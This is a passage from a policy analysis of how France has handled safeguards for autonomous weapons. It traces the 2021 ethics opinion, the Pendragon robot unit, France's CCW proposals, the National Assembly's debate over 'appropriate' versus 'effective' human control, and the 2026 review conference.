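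The senators also describe the operator of a partially autonomous weapon as "sur la boucle" (on the loop), meaning that the operator sets the conditions for its autonomy beforehand. The English phrase usually describes a person who watches a weapon and can override it, so readers might assume that a French operator can stop the weapon, which the senators' definition does not require.

They want the ministry to develop increasingly autonomous defence systems with few new rules, and they warn against forms of human control that are incompatible with operations. Their strongest evidence is the pace of the war in Ukraine, where an opponent takes six weeks on average to find a countermeasure to a new technology. If a French programme needed months to requalify an update, the update would be out of date before it was approved. This supports testing small updates faster, but gives little reason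 to leave out a stop function.

### Pendragon

Pendragon, a project led by AMIAD, is the hardest test of what the ministry adopted, because the ministry itself calls it an autonomous combat unit. Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026) reports that a new phase of trials began on 14 January 2026 at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, where the army trains its officers. The army used Hermione, a hydrogen-powered ground robot, to study autonomy, endurance and how the machines fit into a unit.

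Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, was due to visit AMIAD at Bruz in June. The Ministère des Armées' press note, *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), describes a future unit of drones and ground robots that can cooperate to reach a military objective. AMIAD planned to demonstrate automated identification and firing, the pursuit of an aerial drone, and acoustic detection, all inside an enclosure built for safe testing.

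The army was still promoting the project in early July. According to Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026), the army presented it as "le coup d'après" (the next move), not as a copy of what Ukraine does.

ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which relays a report from the magazine *Le Point*, adds that a small group of soldiers will coordinate the machines through an artificial intelligence system called C2 Pendragon. The robots will carry supplies, and some may carry machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. The drones will conduct reconnaissance and strikes.

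None of this makes Pendragon fully autonomous in the committee's sense. But automated identification and firing are critical functions, so Pendragon would need the safeguards for partially autonomous weapons if the machines performed them without an operator's approval. It is unclear from the press note whether the ministry plans this or plans to have an operator approve each shot while the software only identifies and aims.

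The ministry also did not mention human control, link loss or recall in the note. A press invitation is unlikely to describe technical safeguards, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the machines have them. Still, the ministry advertised automated firing without explaining in the same document who could stop it.

The size of the unit makes the question more pressing. If sixty drones selected targets at once, a single operator as fast as the one at the river crossing would take about seven minutes to check and stop them one by one. Five operators splitting the work equally would still need almost a minute and a half. FMES counts it as an advantage that one operator can supervise several drones, and it is one for moving supplies or watching a road. For attacks, the unit would need either an approval step that holds fire until someone answers or a single order that stops every machine.

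The Bruz site, which AMIAD shares with an electronic warfare centre, is a good place to test such an order. The same visit was due to include the centre, whose newly bought equipment lets forces train under jamming comparable to that in Ukraine and the Middle East. The ministry could jam a group of Pendragon drones there, send a stop order, and record which ones stopped and what the others did. It could then publish at least the general rule, such as whether a drone that loses contact holds its fire, without revealing frequencies or ranges to an enemy.

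### How far the ministry has taken up each safeguard

In the table, "restated" means the ministry repeated a position it already held, and "adopted" means it accepted something new from the committee.

| Safeguard in the 2021 opinion | Ministry's public action | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of fully autonomous weapons (P3) | Restated for use; adopted for export, with development added | Reaction quoted by ActuIA | Official definitions have varied since |
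| Separate treatment of partially autonomous weapons (P5, P6) | Adopted as official vocabulary | December 2024 answer in the Assemblée nationale and March 2026 answer in the Assemblée nationale | No published list of required safeguards |
| Mission limits set by command (G5–G8) | Supported in general terms | AMIAD's director, heard by the Assemblée nationale | No public rule on who may change or cancel a mission |
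| Human control and emergency deactivation (G17) | Human control restated; nothing public on deactivation | February 2023 answer in the Assemblée nationale | No public requirement for an abort or recall function |
| Behaviour after link loss (Appendix 5) | Orders set in advance accepted for jammed missions | AMIAD's director, heard by the Assemblée nationale | No public rule on holding fire, returning or ending the mission |
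| Legal review and qualification (G13, G15, G18) | Procedures from 2019 continued | 2025 opinion of the Defence Ethics Committee | No published results for Pendragon or for any stop function |
| Training (G21–G25) | Principles included in ethics teaching at military schools | February 2023 answer in the Assemblée nationale | No public detail on training operators to stop an attack |
| Regular review of the opinion (G1) | A matter for the committee, which issued a related opinion in 2025 | Chairman's evidence to the Assemblée nationale | No revised version of the 2021 opinion by December 2025 |

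## What France proposed in international talks

Within five months of the opinion, French diplomats were using its two classes of weapon in the CCW talks. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) is a working paper dated 27 September, written for the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to its last paragraph, the proposals draw on earlier French papers and the Defence Ethics Committee's recommendations.

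### The working paper of September 2021

France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons. Each state would regulate partially autonomous weapons through its own national policies, built on five elements:

- *Legal review:* check the weapons' legality throughout their life, using suitable methods.
- *Risk assessment and safeguards:* test the weapons strictly and fit them with technical and organisational safeguards.
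- *Training:* prepare everyone involved in using them.
- *Responsibility:* maintain a chain of responsibility, command and internal control.
- *Human control:* make sure that people always define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise mission framework, and make the critical decisions over the use of force.

France tied each element to one or more of the eleven guiding principles that CCW states had endorsed. This was a sensible tactic in a forum that works by consensus, because states would find it awkward to reject measures based on principles they had accepted.

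The tactic also changed the argument against fully autonomous weapons. The committee had based its case on the chain of command, the French Constitution, humanitarian law and military ethics. The French Constitution does not bind other countries, so French diplomats relied on humanitarian law, human responsibility and accountability. These reasons are more relevant to other countries, but they also apply in part to the weapons that France wanted only to regulate.

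France used the acronym LAWS in the paper for both classes, whereas the English version of the opinion reserves it for fully autonomous weapons.

### The paper compared with the opinion

| Subject | Opinion, April 2021 | Working paper, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Can change their rules beyond the mission framework and act without situation assessment by command | Can act without human supervision or a chain of command, by setting their own objectives or changing their programme or mission framework without human validation |
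| What states should give up | Use, manufacture and export | Development, acquisition and use |
| Limits on partially autonomous weapons | Time, space and conditions | A "specific framework of action" |
| Safeguards | Part of the definition of a partially autonomous weapon | A separate duty for states |
| Training | Soldiers, engineers, researchers, diplomats and political authorities | Personnel involved in using the weapons |
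| Learning during a mission | Allowed under clear conditions | Not mentioned |
| Cancelling a mission | Reserved for the chain of command | Not mentioned |
| Means of intervention | Necessary, with five examples | Not mentioned |
| Emergency deactivation | Included if appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Loss of contact | A question for the legal review | Not mentioned |

Some of France's changes improve on the opinion. Under the opinion, a weapon with fixed rules and no safeguards belongs to neither class. France removed safeguards from the definition of partially autonomous weapons, so such a weapon now falls under it and its owner has a duty to add them. The paper also calls for technical *and* organisational safeguards, the stricter of the two wordings in the opinion's principle P5. These safeguards must prevent failures, misuse, "diversion" and the surrender of human prerogatives. Naming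 diversion as well as misuse covers hijacking more clearly than the opinion's English version does.

Dropping the ban on exports matters less than it seems, because a state that neither develops nor acquires a weapon has none to sell. But a company could still supply targeting software to a country outside the agreement.

The new definition of a fully autonomous weapon is harder to judge. The committee's definition rules out a drone that can enlarge its own search area, even if an operator can recall it. Under the paper, a government could argue that the drone is acceptable because the operator provides a "form of human supervision". But if the drone can keep enlarging its search area after the link fails, it is "capable of" acting without supervision, and states should renounce it.

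France was also ambiguous about who decides to fire. According to the paper, humans always make "critical decisions over the use of force". If these include the decision to attack a particular vehicle, the phrase contradicts the paper's definition, which lets command assign engagement to the weapon. If they include only the decision to launch the mission, the phrase adds little to the duty to set a mission framework. Diplomats may have found the ambiguity useful, because states that want a person to decide on every strike and states that don't could both accept the sentence.

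### Why the paper does not mention a stop function

The paper's three-page length is a weak explanation for the omission. France used some of that space to give altitude hold and camouflage as examples of harmless functions, and a reference to stopping a weapon would have taken half a line.

The wish for agreement explains more, since requiring any specific device would have given some government a reason to object. The paper's title includes the phrase "possible consensus recommendations". Many armed forces, including the French, have missiles that nobody can recall after launch. A general duty to prevent failures rules out none of these missiles, and it also leaves France free to build drones that keep working under jamming. No French document gives this as the reason, but it fits the rest of the paper, in which France warned against unduly hampering technical progress.

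Emergency deactivation and the five means of intervention are all optional in the opinion, so diplomats looking for the committee's firm demands could reasonably leave them out. But they also left out the *ability* to intervene, which the French text of paragraph 133 treats as necessary, so the paper is weaker than the opinion on that point.

The paper covers the ability to stop a weapon at most indirectly. It calls for sufficient human control during use, which continues after launch, and an abort device could count as one of the "mitigation measures" in the heading of the second element. But the duty under that heading is to *prevent* failures, and a state could claim to meet it with good testing alone. The last paragraph refers to the opinion, but that doesn't oblige any other government to read G17.

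### From national measures to a binding protocol

The 2021 paper had little immediate effect. The CCW review conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. In *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, Bannenberg (2022) called this a missed opportunity to secure meaningful human control and asked whether states should negotiate outside the convention.

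France stayed inside it, and its two-part structure gained support. Cottier describes a "two-tier approach" that a group of European states proposed to the expert group. States would first recognise that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful. They would then regulate other weapons with elements of autonomy, through appropriate human control, human responsibility and measures to reduce risk. The first part is more modest than the French paper, because states would recognise that existing law already forbids these weapons without promising never to develop them.

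Cottier supported the two-part approach and wanted a binding text in the long run, with a code of conduct in the meantime. He also thought that people might have to intervene while a weapon was selecting and attacking targets, to make up for mistakes in its design or activation. The approach is therefore compatible with a power to intervene, even though France didn't include one in its version.

By December 2024, France, Germany, Bulgaria, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway had jointly submitted proposals for the approach, according to a French foreign ministry answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The ministry now wanted a legally binding additional protocol to the CCW. This went further than France's 2021 proposal for a "normative and operational framework" that states would carry out through national policies.

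After helping to negotiate a compromise, France also voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria and other states brought to the UN General Assembly in 2024. But the foreign ministry did not want the consultations under the resolution to duplicate the work in Geneva or draw experts away from it, and it expected Russia to use the consultations as a pretext for further obstruction.

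### Two political declarations

Outside the CCW, France has accepted wording on deactivation in the political declaration on responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. In March 2026, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the armed forces ministry listed the declaration among the international efforts in which France takes part.

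The commitment is not legally binding and gives deactivation only as an example, much as G17 does. But the declaration applies to military artificial intelligence in general, including the decision-support software that the ethics committee set aside. It also shows that the United States, which opposes a binding treaty, can accept a text that mentions switching systems off, which French diplomats couldn't have known in 2021.

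In February 2025, when France hosted an international summit on artificial intelligence (AI), a group of states issued the Paris declaration on maintaining human control over weapons that use AI. Human control is the least opposed part of the French position, because governments can agree on it while disagreeing about what it has to include.

### "Appropriate" or "effective" control

On 17 June 2026, French deputies debated the wording on human control in a draft resolution in favour of a treaty (Pribetich, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*). Pribetich's draft referred to "effective" human control over any decision to use lethal force. Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, proposed "appropriate" control instead, which she said was the position France had defended in the CCW expert group for years.

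The note attached to her amendment explains most fully what French negotiators mean by the word. The degree and timing of control depend on the weapon, the mission and the context. Control includes everything people do beforehand, such as checking data, evaluating the system and setting limits of time and space. Stronger control beforehand allows more autonomy later, so on this view a drone can be under appropriate human control even when nobody can communicate with it.

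Pribetich opposed the change. In his view, control is effective when a person understands the system well enough, can detect its errors, has the time and means to intervene, and has the power to modify, ignore or stop what it does. The committee rejected Le Grip's amendment.

Neither word works for every weapon. Pribetich's test would rule out close-in ship defence, where nobody has time to intervene. Le Grip's would allow a drone to search a populated district for six hours with no means of recall, as long as officers had prepared the mission carefully. Requiring a means of intervention wherever a person would have time to use it would deal with both cases, but it would be stricter than anything in France's 2021 paper.

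The deputies did accept another of Le Grip's amendments. The draft resolution used a definition from the expert group covering any weapon that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. Her amendment added that this definition excludes partially autonomous weapons. She was worried about systems in service or under development, such as missile defences.

This is hard to reconcile with the two-part approach. In 2021, France placed both classes within the scope of the future rules so that states could ban one and regulate the other. If partially autonomous weapons fall outside a treaty's definition, the second half of the French proposal has nothing to regulate. Yann Hwang, France's former representative in the expert group, told Pribetich that technical definitions of autonomy had been an obstacle to agreement in the talks.

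### The expert group's text and the 2026 review conference

In 2023 the expert group received a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, developed these elements in a "rolling text" that it revised between sessions. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists France among the more active countries at the March 2026 session, with at least five interventions. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each made ten or more.

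By 4 September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had backed the text as a basis for negotiations, but the versions they backed predated the final session. The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down.

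Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft. France also wanted a binding protocol but was not one of the seven sponsors.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold describes how the mandate shrank over the week:

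1. A clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, states were discussing whether to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
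5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, but the Swiss news agency reported in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) that a binding agreement remained out of reach for now.

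Jurist and Løvold both say that the United States and Russia, not France, weakened the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The talks stay in the CCW, as France wanted, but France did not get a commitment to a binding protocol. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may hurt France more, because the two terms match the two halves of its approach. France will have to argue for both halves again from 2027.

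### Whether the rules need the main military powers

Other governments and campaigners want broader rules, faster adoption or both. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots pointed to broad support for a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as states that either support a treaty or are open to negotiating one. The campaign also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. France's 2021 paper does not propose such a ban, and the ethics committee left the question to each legal review.

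The French foreign ministry responded to calls for a separate treaty in a December 2024 reply published by the Assemblée nationale. It described the CCW as the only forum where states can propose measures that everyone accepts, and that the countries able to build these weapons will therefore carry out. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not cover two of the most important arsenals.

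The deputy Aurélien Saintoul, quoted by Pribetich, called this position hypocritical because France can blame Russia for a deadlock that France has chosen not to leave. Pribetich was gentler, valuing the expert group's work but wanting willing states to move ahead after thirteen years of talks. He argued that treaties can change how armies and arms makers behave, even in countries that don't sign. Le Grip replied that a separate conference would have no clear legal basis.

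The November result strengthens the critics' case. The main powers take part in the talks, but each can veto any rule, so their participation doesn't mean they will accept one. The French argument is still reasonable for a ban on a class of weapons, because a country that gives up weapons its enemies keep may be at a disadvantage. It is less convincing for a means of stopping one's own weapons, which protects civilians and a country's own troops even if the enemy has nothing similar. An enemy could attack the abort channel, but Russia signing an agreement would not reduce that risk.

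France could also raise the subject in the expert group in 2027, starting from the wording the United States has already accepted in the political declaration. Russia would be harder to persuade, because it objected in November even to the word "negotiate".
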